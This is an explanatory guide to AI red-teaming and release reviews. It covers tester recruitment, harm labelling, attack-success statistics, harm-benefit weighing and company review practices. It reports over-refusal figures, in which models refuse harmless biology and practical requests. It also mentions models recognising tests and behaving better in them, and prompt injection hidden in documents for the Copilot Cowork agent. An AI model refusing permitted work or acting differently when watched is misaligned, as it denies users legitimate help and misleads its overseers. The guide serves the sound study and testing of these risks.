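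This is one small team's account of its own system. Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge that the cards are also difficult to read for the lawyers who would rely on the reports. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a single list of qualities to cover. The record of failed versions would still be valuable at a large company. Developers normally publish system cards only for models they release, so outsiders may learn little about one that a company drops, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. An ethics team can keep such records internally, with the test result, the threshold and the name of whoever made the decision.

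## How to red-team a product for harm

Many of the results in a system card come from *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully. The company can then fix the faults before customers run into them or criminals exploit them. The term comes from the military, and by the 1960s the US armed forces were using "red team" for staff who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*.

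Red-teaming can uncover new kinds of harm but takes far more human effort than running a benchmark, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Its advice comes from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers can put to any model, which makes models easy to compare, but it covers only harms that somebody has already described.

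### Choose the harms

Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the damage a product could do, then work backwards to how someone might cause it. They find that this produces more useful results than starting from a list of known attacks. They choose which harms to test for by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can handle only basic chemistry may not need testing for weapons risks. A model that summarises patient records needs much more testing than the same model used to help write short stories.

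A team that has filled in a foresight chart already has a list of harms to test. For the photo-describing app, the list includes the app misreading the dose on a medicine bottle and a man using it to learn strangers' names from their badges. Testers have to play both the hostile man and the person who only wants to take a painkiller. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. In some of Microsoft's red-teaming operations, testers played chatbot users who had lost a loved one or were thinking of harming themselves.

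The team should describe each harm as a result that a tester either produces or doesn't, such as "the app states a wrong dose", and decide in advance how often it would tolerate that result. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for planning an exercise covers the acceptable level of risk, the exact version under test and the safeguards already in place.

Testers with precise goals may miss anything outside them, but with vague goals they tend to pursue whatever is easiest to provoke. A team can give most of the time to its written goals and leave the rest for open exploration.

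### Recruit the testers

| Testers | Reason to use them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | They can test early versions and confidential features | They may be unwilling to recommend stopping a colleague's launch |
| Outsiders | They don't depend on the launch | They usually have no power to enforce their advice |
| Subject experts | They can judge answers about medicine, weapons or computer security | They are scarce, and the choice of experts determines which harms get attention |
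| Ordinary users | They make the mistakes that customers will make | In short sessions, they look for easy faults |
| Automated attackers | They can make thousands of tries | They tend to repeat the kinds of harm they learned from |

An early exercise at Anthropic shows how much red-teaming depends on recruitment. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to make the company's models behave badly. About 80% of the attempts came from roughly 50 people. Some workers, who earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, reused one template for insults and changed only a word or two each time.

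The crowdworkers' testing also had gaps. None tried to get the models to write harmful computer code, although the models had learned from code. Some asked for instructions that only a weapons expert or a chemist could evaluate. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25 and one had difficulty seeing. The photo app's team needs blind testers, so a similar group would be little help to them.

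Companies now combine several kinds of tester. Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general testing over the past year, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluated Copilot Health, as did members of the public, and the product's team ran separate red-teaming exercises on unusual cases. Google has specialists lead its content tests and uses automated attackers to test more widely.

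The language of a prompt can also affect how a model responds. Microsoft's testers tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals held up surprisingly well in all four, even though the final stage of training was only in English. All four are major written languages, so the result may not apply to smaller ones. Testers who know the culture are also more likely to notice an insult that a translation would hide.

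### Decide what they can reach

Testers can work on the *bare model*, without filters or other outer safeguards, or on the finished product. By testing the bare model, a team learns how much the safeguards have to stop and what people could obtain if one failed. Tests of the finished product show what customers will encounter, including faults in the ordinary software around the model. In one video-processing product, Microsoft's red team found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems, a fault that testing the model alone would not have exposed. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

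Microsoft first tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 without safety filters, and it produced a limited set of harmful pictures. Testers then turned on filters for requests and finished pictures, and tried again with the company's own collection of hostile requests. A few mild or ambiguous pictures still got through, so the team added more detectors, ran an outside benchmark and finished with a child safety review. Testing only the finished product would not have shown whether the model itself was safe or the filters were blocking its harmful pictures.

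The team should also test each kind of input separately. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a Microsoft model that accepted text and pictures was much easier to abuse through pictures. The photo app's input is almost all pictures, so its team can't rely on a language model's good results with text.

Testers need roughly the time, money and access of the people they are imitating. These range from a bored teenager's evening and free account to the months and budget a fraud ring may have. Giving testers more access than any attacker would have lets them find faults faster, but the team's report should describe that access so that readers don't mistake the results for ordinary risk.

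### Run the sessions

In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, testers wrote a short description of their plan before each attempt. They then held a conversation with the model, usually of one to four turns, and at each turn chose the more harmful of two possible responses. Seeing two responses doubled the chances of catching a bad one. At the end, testers rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. They considered themselves successful about 35% of the time.

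The team should record the version, settings, request, response and number of tries for every attempt. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a single harmful response shows that the fault exists but not how common it is. Repeating the request gives a rough rate, and automation helps most with this step. Microsoft built PyRIT, a tool it has released for others to use, partly for this purpose.

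How much time testers have also affects what they find. In the crowdsourced exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, people spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies described testing that lasted six or seven months before release. Testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. A log of the hours spent on each harm would help readers tell whether testers found nothing on a subject or never tried it.

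### Label and rank the findings

Someone then has to decide which outputs are harmful, and people often disagree. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the attempts. Agreement between the reviewers and the original tester on the five-point scale was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original tester.

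Software gives more consistent labels, but different programs apply different standards. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common labelling methods to 1,040 responses that two older Meta models gave under attack. For the newer of the two, the share of responses labelled harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the method, while a human labeller found 5.0%. One program rated the older model as more vulnerable and another the newer one, though the human labels showed little difference between them.

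Some of this was error. One program flagged 34 of the newer model's responses that the human had passed, but 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The share of responses judged harmful also depends on which scores count as harmful. One program scored responses from 1 to 5, and it gave 4.6% of them a 3 or higher but only 1.3% a 5.

Wan and colleagues recommend writing down what counts as harm and checking the software against a small sample that people have labelled. Their own standard depended on the kind of danger. For weapons or hacking, any response that supplied steps counted as harmful, even if the steps would not work. A fake news story counted only if it could plausibly do harm, which excluded obvious jokes. One of the researchers did all the human labelling, so other people might judge harm differently.

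The results also suggest that a team can save labour by running several programs and having people read the responses on which the programs disagree, plus a sample of the rest. The eight methods disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 responses, but these included 39 of the 48 that the human labelled harmful.

The team also has to rank the findings, and the usual scales help only a little. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* grades security flaws from low to critical, but classes harmful content only as in or out of scope for investigation. An ethics team can rank content by the injury it could cause, how often it appeared in repeated tests, and whether an ordinary user could trigger it by accident. By these criteria, the photo app's wrong doses rank above a rude description of someone's clothing.

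### Fix the faults and test again

Microsoft's red team only finds faults, and product teams have to fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of testing and fixing, partly because a fix can introduce new risks.

A fix can also make the product less useful. In the experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, one of the hardest systems to attack wrote 16 answers to each message and showed the tester only the two that a scoring program rated least harmful. Those answers tended to be harmless because they were evasive. Microsoft knew that its stricter child-safety setting for MAI-Image-1 would block some acceptable pictures, and accepted this because the risk was so serious. A retest should therefore include harmless requests, to measure how often the model refuses them because they resemble harmful ones (*over-refusal*).

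Teams often measure how well a fix works by the change in the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that testers or software judge successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are unsound. As an analogy, they point out that no one would compare the share of patients who survive three years on one treatment with the share who survive two years on another.

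The number of tries can cause the same problem. Suppose a request produces a harmful output 1% of the time. A tester who tries it once has a 1% chance of seeing a harmful output, but one who tries it 50 times has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. A team that allowed 50 tries before the fix and one try afterwards would record a large improvement even if nothing had changed. For a fair comparison, the team has to keep the requests, the number of tries, the labelling method and the other settings the same.

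Developers may fix only the examples they saw, so the testers should keep some of their requests hidden from the product team and use them in the retest. The testers also need time to look for new ways to cause the same harm, as a real attacker would.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent tries and see no harmful output. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of 300 clean tries in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

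(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If red-teamers try n times and get no harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 such tries, the true rate may be far below 1%, but the test can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 harmful outputs over a million uses.

| Clean tries | Upper 95% bound | Harmful outputs per million uses at that rate |
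|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. They can also apply it to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 60 of the photo app's 300 tries involved medicine labels, the bound for those labels is 5%.

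Before launching MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026, Microsoft staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated pictures and judged a very small number potentially harmful. These were ambiguous cases, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Even if staff had found none in 2,000, the upper bound on the rate of harmful pictures would have been 0.15%, or 1,500 per million.

These bounds assume the tries are independent and randomly sampled from what people will do with the product. Red-teaming meets neither condition. Testers choose difficult requests on purpose, so they may see far more failures than ordinary users would. But real attackers may have more time and skill, and the public will think of requests the testers didn't. A team can't tell from the exercise alone whether its estimate is too high or too low.

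The attempts are also not independent of one another. A crowdworker who fills in the same template 100 times learns little after the first few attempts, so 300 attempts of that kind are much weaker evidence than 300 independent ones.

Harmful outputs can also slip past the labelling. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. One of the labelling programs that Wan and colleagues tested missed 21 of the 48 harmful responses. If a team's program missed the same share, 300 tries with no harm flagged would put the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs at about 1.8% instead of 1%. Recent models can also often recognise a test, and may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

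Red-teaming is better for finding out what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does. A team that needs a rate should measure it separately, by labelling a random sample of requests from trial users who have agreed to this.

### Objections to red-teaming

Google's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, and Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations, 1.5 times as many as the year before. Microsoft's team could have tested only a small fraction of the products and features that the company reviews each year. These figures, like the count of those reviews, measure workload rather than the number of faults found or fixed.

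Feffer and colleagues doubt that red-teaming proves much. They examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2 and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold a model. The goals were often vague, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and it was often unclear whether developers had dealt with the problems. They conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures regulators without solving much.

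Feffer and colleagues' evidence about releases is weaker than it looks, because they found their six cases by searching for public reports, and companies seldom publish reports on models they abandon. Developers can also reduce a harm without cancelling a release. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so Feffer and colleagues want companies to keep doing it alongside other tests. Their complaint about vague goals is fair, and a team can address it by writing down its goals and limits before it starts.

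Some harms don't show in any single output. An image generator that nearly always draws bosses as men and their secretaries as women is faulty, even though one such picture is not a problem. Testers can catch this by repeating requests. Microsoft's red team described people at work without giving their gender, sent each description to an image generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Repetition will not reveal what happens when most employers buy the same hiring program, or when somebody comes to depend on a chatbot over many months. For those harms, a company needs impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards.

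The work can also hurt the testers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that content moderators mostly review material other people made, whereas red-teamers play a role and help create the distressing material themselves. There is little research on red-teamers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who work with harmful content and interviewed 22, but only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red-teaming. Most of the people who worked for Ganguli and colleagues said they enjoyed the work, but the reviewers' well-being survey was optional, so it may have missed those who found the work upsetting.

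*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists several protections for testers, including content warnings, breaks, mood checks and the right to opt out or choose topics. These are easy to provide, but if every tester avoids the worst subjects, whoever runs the exercise has to track the gaps and fill them with willing specialists or automated tests.

The hardest objection to answer is that red-teaming results often stay secret. Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to public examples of harmful behaviour. Companies fear embarrassment, but they also have a good reason to be cautious, because an example can help an attacker. Ganguli and colleagues published their red-team attempts with a datasheet, while acknowledging that somebody could use them to train a more harmful model. A company that withholds examples can still publish who did the testing,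 how long they had, what it cost and which risks they knowingly left out.

### How to tell whether an exercise mattered

A red-team exercise can affect a release only if the findings, ranked by importance, reach the people who decide while there is still time to act. Each finding also needs a named owner, because a red team usually can't make the fix itself. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking who is in charge of each fix and how the team will check that it works.

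A simple register can hold all of this. The example below is invented and covers a version of the photo app due for release on 1 October.

| Finding | Rank, with date | Owner | Fix | Result after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a wrong dose from a medicine label in 9 of 300 tries | 1, on 2 September | Head of text recognition | The app declines to read doses | No doses read out in 300 new tries; the app also refuses 12 of 200 food labels |
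| Reads out strangers' name badges in 140 of 200 tries | 2, on 2 September | Privacy lead | The app leaves out names on badges | Names read out in 3 of 200 new tries |
| Describes a crying child as happy in 4 of 100 tries | 3, on 29 September | None | None | Not tested |

The first two findings had owners four weeks before the release, and the retests give some evidence that the fixes worked. The third was reported two days before the release and has no owner, so the app will probably ship with the fault. An outsider who sees only the number of findings would count all three as successes for the red team.

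The register should also include doubts that no measurement supports. OpenAI's testers were right that something was off about a 2025 update to GPT-4o, although they had only a feeling to go on.

A good entry may still leave a decision to make. The photo app no longer reads out doses, but it now refuses to read 6% of food labels, which blind users have good reason to want read aloud. The testers can measure this rate, but the release reviewers have to decide whether the protection is worth it.

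## How to weigh harms against benefits and review a release

The reviewers of the photo-describing app have to decide whether preventing wrong doses is worth refusing 6% of food labels. A wrong dose could put a user in hospital. When the app refuses a food label, the user usually has to wait for a neighbour, but someone with a nut allergy might guess whether the food is safe. The reviewers can't determine from test results alone how many refused labels are worth accepting to prevent one wrong dose.

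### Why ethics teams start from harms

The product team routinely argues for the benefits. Unless an ethics team has prepared a comparable file on harms, reviewers who weigh only what they are given will lean towards release.

The people harmed are often not the people who benefit. A patient who takes a drug gets the cure and the side effects, and can decide whether the exchange is worth it, but a stranger whose name the photo app reads from a badge gets nothing in return.

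Mitchell argues that people whom society or technology has already harmed are often best able to recognise the risk of it happening again. A company that employs few of them will probably underestimate harms, which is another reason to give harms extra attention.

Safety engineers start from harms too. Ziosi and colleagues point out that international standards define risk in two ways. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO 31000, which is for organisations of every kind, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so it also counts opportunities. A company that follows only ISO 31000 can record lost sales and injuries to users in the same risk register.

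### What caution costs

Delaying a release also harms people. If the photo app comes out six months late, blind people spend six more months asking others to read their post. They seldom complain, because they don't know what they are missing, so the harm from delay is as easy to overlook as a harm that an ethics team prevented.

Over-refusal is easier to measure, although the result depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often current models refused several sets of harmless requests. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of requests in XSTest, an older set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. A company could truthfully quote either range, but neither gives the rate in ordinary use, because both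 sets consist of requests chosen to provoke refusals.

The same research shows why a team needs to know which part of a product is refusing requests. On a third set, OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the requests. A separate classifier blocked 17.4%, and the model refused the other 6.2%. Retraining the model to be more helpful would not remove the classifier's blocks, which account for nearly three-quarters of the failures.

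Refusal rates can be much higher in subjects that worry developers. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology research requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These figures are rough because the test included only 12 such requests, each tried five times. Wording greatly affected some other models' refusal rates. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the full set of biology requests in their original form and 86.7% under one alternative framing.

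When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards passed many questions to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who gave Fable 5 long practical tasks reported that it refused about 35% of them, sometimes because it mistook ordinary science for something dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in August that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The company expected the largest improvement on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

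For about two months, people with ordinary health questions often received answers from a weaker model. The company's caution also hurt the company itself. The founder of a firm that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic's choice was still defensible because it could loosen a filter in August, but nobody could undo an attack with a biological weapon that happened in July. Reviewers should give more weight to a harm that is hard to reverse than to an inconvenience they can remove in the next update. This argument is much weaker for the food labels, where mistakes in either direction would have more ordinary consequences.

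Another objection to starting from harms is that a list of them doesn't tell anyone what to build. The photo app's team could clear every entry in its register by having the app refuse every request. Blind people would still have to take their medicine, and the list wouldn't prompt the team to look for a safer way to help them, such as having the app scan the barcode and read the dose from a pharmacy's records.

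Google makes a broader version of this objection in *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, which describes responsibility as having "two aspects", reducing risks and helping to improve people's lives. The company's progress report similarly states that responsibility is "not only about stopping bad outcomes".

Counting benefits in an ethics review is ethically right, because withholding something useful can wrong people. But it creates an organisational risk, because a product team can then present the launch itself as its contribution to responsibility. A company that counts benefits should demand the same evidence for them as for harms. The photo app's product manager would have to show how many blind people it helps, what it helps them with, and how much better it is than the app they use now.

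### Starting from rights

In her 2023 statement to members of Congress, Mitchell compared predicting every harm to catching fish in the sea with bare hands. She suggested starting instead with the rights that should not be violated. Developers would make people's needs and values the goal of the system, then work out how to achieve it. She thinks this approach suits systems built for a particular task much better than "general" ones, to which developers try to add values afterwards.

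For the photo app, a team might begin with a blind person's right to know what medicine she is taking, which gives the engineers something to build. A stranger's right to privacy then limits how they build it.

Rights are harder to apply when they conflict. Sighted people at a conference can read name badges, and a blind delegate has a good claim to the same information. An app that leaves out every name protects strangers in the street but puts her at a disadvantage at the conference. A list of rights won't rank these two claims. The team might allow badge-reading only at events where the organisers have told people about it, but it would still need to test whether a stalker could get round the restriction. Rights help a team set goals and limits, but the team has to study harms to find out whether it has stayed within those limits.

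### Google's principles before and after 2025

Google's AI Principles show the difference between a limit and a balance. In 2018, Google promised to proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks, which is a balance. It also listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
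- surveillance that breaks international norms
- technologies meant for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or with generally recognised international law.

The first entry also required weighing benefits against risks, since Google allowed itself to proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three were limits, so a reviewer could reject a weapon without estimating how much good it might do.

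Google revised the principles on 4 February 2025. It kept the balance almost word for word in *Our AI Principles*, now under the heading "Bold innovation", but removed the list. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reports that a spokesperson, when asked about the change, shared a company blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

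In the new text, Google still promises oversight and due diligence to align its work with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls this reference "almost meaningless". That is harsh, but the centre has a point, because outsiders can catch a company that builds a weapon after promising not to, but can hardly show that its due diligence failed to align with a principle. Google always interpreted its own list, so the old limits were never as firm as a law. But under the published principles, a weapons project now has to be weighed like any other.

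### A worked example

Weighing harms against benefits can also go wrong when a company simply adds them up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company plans to offer a health chatbot to a million people. It expects the chatbot to help 20,000 of them over a year, for instance by persuading someone to see a doctor in time, and to harm 1,000, for instance by telling someone that a dangerous symptom is nothing. Of the million users, 50,000 write in a language that the chatbot handles badly.

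| | Users | Helped | Harmed | Helped for each person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| The group | 50,000 | 500 | 800 | 0.6 |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 19,500 | 200 | 97.5 |

The total supports release, because the chatbot helps 20 people for each one it harms. A company could honestly say that the overall benefits substantially outweigh the risks. But the group makes up 5% of the users and suffers 80% of the harm. Its members have a 1.6% chance of being hurt, 76 times the chance for everyone else, and the chatbot hurts more of them than it helps. This doesn't show in the total because the other 950,000 people gain so much.

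Counting heads also assumes that each harm is as large as each benefit. Let w be the number of times worse a typical harm is than a typical benefit is good. A release to everyone does more good than harm only if:

20,000 > 1,000 × w, so w < 20

If the typical benefit is a saved trip to the pharmacist and the typical harm is an untreated heart attack, w is far above 20 and the release fails even on the total. To pass for the group, w would have to be below 0.625, which means a typical harm would have to matter less than a typical benefit. Reviewers will never know w exactly, but they can usually agree on whether it is above or below 20.

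The company has several options. In the third row below, the chatbot passes the group's questions about symptoms to a nurse. We assume that this prevents 700 of the 800 harms and that 100 people give up before they get help.

| Decision | Helped in the first year | Harmed in the first year | Result in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 20,000 | 1,000 | 500 helped, 800 harmed |
| Leave the group out | 19,500 | 200 | Nobody helped or harmed |
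| Pass the group's symptom questions to a nurse | 19,900 | 300 | 400 helped, 100 harmed |
| Delay for everyone by three months, with no other change | 15,000 | 750 | 375 helped, 600 harmed |

Delay on its own is the worst choice in the table. It deprives 5,000 people of the help they would have had, and the chatbot still does the group more harm than good once it is released. Delay makes sense only if the team will use the time to fix something.

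Leaving the group out takes help away from 500 people through no fault of their own, even though it looks good numerically. If the language closely tracks ethnic origin, it may also be illegal. Many of those people will use the chatbot anyway, in a second language they write less well. Passing certain questions to a nurse is better because it restricts the dangerous use without excluding the group. If nurses aren't available yet, the company could release the chatbot to everyone else, tell the group why they have to wait, and give them a date.

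The right fix depends on the cause. If the chatbot misreads words for symptoms, the team needs better data in that language. That data won't help if the chatbot interprets the words correctly but recommends clinics that don't exist where people live.

The team can do this only if it measures the group separately and includes enough of its members. A trial of 1,000 randomly chosen users would contain about 50 people from the group. Even with a true harm rate of 1.6%, there is a 45% chance that none of those 50 would be harmed. With 300 people from the group, that chance falls below 1%.

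Before adding up harms and benefits, reviewers should ask whether the product would leave any group worse off. If it would, the company should not release it to that group in its present form, even if the benefits are greater overall.

### A release review, step by step

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out one of the most detailed procedures for reviewing a system before launch. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, including Mitchell and Gebru. The team borrowed from aerospace, medicine and finance, where companies have long had to keep records that an auditor can follow. They warn that a proper audit is "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

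Two invented projects illustrate the audit procedure: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and software that screens reports of child abuse. The audit has five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, look at similar systems, and ask who could be affected | The product team's requirements and stated principles; an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
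| Mapping | Find out who built which part, interview them, and begin a list of possible failures | A map of the people involved; interview findings; the list of failures |
| Artifact collection | Check that the product team has written the required documents | A checklist, datasheets and model cards |
| Testing | Try to cause the failures that matter most | Test results; a chart ranking each risk by likelihood and severity |
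| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes | A plan for reducing risks; a history of the design; a summary report |

The list of failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers use to work out how each part of a design could fail and what would happen next. For the photo booth, one failure is a camera that doesn't take a picture of autistic customers, or of people from cultures where they're expected not to smile in formal photographs. For the child abuse software, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death.

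Raji and colleagues leave open which systems deserve a full audit, but no company can give every feature the same attention, so it has to triage. Triage works best with factual questions, such as "Can it read medicine labels?", because somebody else can check the answers. A product manager who is asked "Is this product risky?" may be tempted to say no. The company should send a product to full review if the worst plausible harm is severe, even when few people will use it.

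**Evidence.** The reviewers should refuse to begin until they have the impact assessment, the datasheet, the model card with results by group, and the red team's register. Raji and colleagues found that such documents are often scattered or missing, and note that auditors can sometimes make the product team write them afterwards. They also advise against yes-or-no questions, because people tick the boxes without thinking. The company should also provide evidence of benefit.

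The reviewers also need a standard for judging the evidence. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a classifier's results must be across groups to be acceptable. They don't answer, but they point out that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk. Each company has to set its own levels, preferably before it sees the test results.

**Who takes part.** The product lead should present the case and answer questions. The reviewers need to include people who understand the model, the law, security and the subject, which for the health chatbot means a doctor. Raji and colleagues consider independent experts and members of marginalised groups essential, since developers can't always see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking people, after a first assessment, whether they might later have reason to regret the decision.

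**Who can block a release.** The weakest part of Raji and colleagues' audit model is that it gives nobody a veto. The auditors present their findings to the leadership and the product team, and the plan they help to write can "better inform deployment decisions", but a product lead who disagrees can go ahead anyway. A workable rule is that the head of the ethics team can put a release on hold, and that only a named executive above the product lead can lift the hold, by giving written reasons.

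**The outcome.** A review should end in one of five decisions.

| Decision | When it fits | What it would mean for the health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The remaining harms are within the agreed limits for every group | Offer it to everyone and monitor the results |
| Fix first | The fault and the remedy are both known | Pass the group's symptom questions to a nurse, then retest |
| Restrict | It is safe for some uses or users | Offer general health information but no advice on symptoms |
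| Delay | Nobody knows enough to decide | Recruit 300 people from the group for another trial |
| Decline | No available change makes it acceptable | Drop it, and record why |

In Raji and colleagues' examples, the photo booth gets approval with conditions. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces, switch the smile trigger off by default and ask customers' permission before using it. The child abuse screening software may be stalled or cancelled, partly because the team may not be able to make the changes the software needs.

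The company should keep the review documents together, whatever it decides. Medical device makers keep a design history file that records what they decided at each stage and why, and Raji and colleagues propose the same for algorithms. If a harm comes to light two years after launch, the company can check the file to see whether anybody had foreseen it.

### Reviews at Microsoft, Google and Meta

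Microsoft gives the fullest public account of its reviews. Its Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 450 arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of those involved agents or similar software that acts with some independence, and nearly 30% were systems built for a particular customer. About a fifth of the customer-specific systems were for healthcare and life sciences.

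The nearly 2,500 broader reviews of generative AI that year average about ten per working day. At that rate, few can have resembled the audit that Raji and colleagues describe, so the questionnaire that sorts the products matters a great deal.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a separate category of "restricted" uses, with specific limits on development or deployment. The company says it will pause development and deployment of its most capable models if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. When a product team has done its own red-teaming, Microsoft reviews that work before launch.

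Microsoft's review of Copilot Cowork is a good example of a full review. Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails, arranges meetings and carries out other tasks in a user's work account. Microsoft gave it a Sensitive Use review because it can take actions as well as answer questions. The reviewers and the company's AI Red Team identified the main dangers, including inaccurate work, harmful content, and instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page for the agent to obey.

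The product team tested for these and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission at the start. It can access only what the user could already access, and it refuses to judge an individual employee's performance. Microsoft then offered it to a limited set of customers in late March 2026 and released it generally in June.

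The case study is much less informative about the evidence. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but doesn't give the baseline or the size of the difference. It doesn't identify a result that would have stopped the release. Readers also can't tell which safeguards the review added and which the product team had planned anyway. For example, customers might have demanded an approval step before sending an email even without an ethics review.

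Google has forums that approve its models and products. It also has an AGI Futures Council, whose members include senior managers and members of the parent company's board. The council advises on the long-term effects of AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, but does not approve launches. Google restricts some releases by expanding to new languages and regions in phases. It also published a report on why it considered Gemini 3 safe to deploy, which is more explanation than most products get. But Google does not name the members of its approval forums or give an example of something they turned down.

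Meta has gone furthest in replacing human reviewers with automation. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve an update before its release. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements that the team itself would confirm it had met. The documents suggested that Meta was considering automation even for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

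Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, warned that self-assessments had in the past turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks.

Companies can reasonably use software to sort products, as Microsoft also does, because minor changes such as a new font don't need a committee's approval. But it is dangerous to let software make the final decision based on answers from people who want to launch. A company can check for missed risks by having independent staff re-review a random sample of the products the software cleared. If they examine 300 and find no serious risk that the software missed, the true rate of such misses among cleared products is probably below 1%.

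No large AI company appears to publish how many of its reviews ended in a change or a refusal. Microsoft publishes the number of submissions. The seven case studies listed in its *Principles and approach* or printed in its 2026 report all describe products that the company released.

A company could publish the missing figures without revealing secrets. It would need to count how many products it approved unchanged, changed, restricted, delayed and declined, and how many teams withdrew before a decision. Few refusals wouldn't prove that the review was weak, because teams may learn what will fail and stop proposing it. But if reviewers approved nearly everything unchanged for years, the company would have to explain what purpose the review served.

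### Review of research

Companies also review research papers before their staff publish them. A university ethics board is a poor model for this review because, under US federal rules, such boards protect the people who take part in a study and should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. A paper on face recognition can satisfy such a board and still help somebody build a surveillance system.

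Company reviewers normally check papers for trade secrets and legal problems. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a round of review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. One manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers for competitive reasons.

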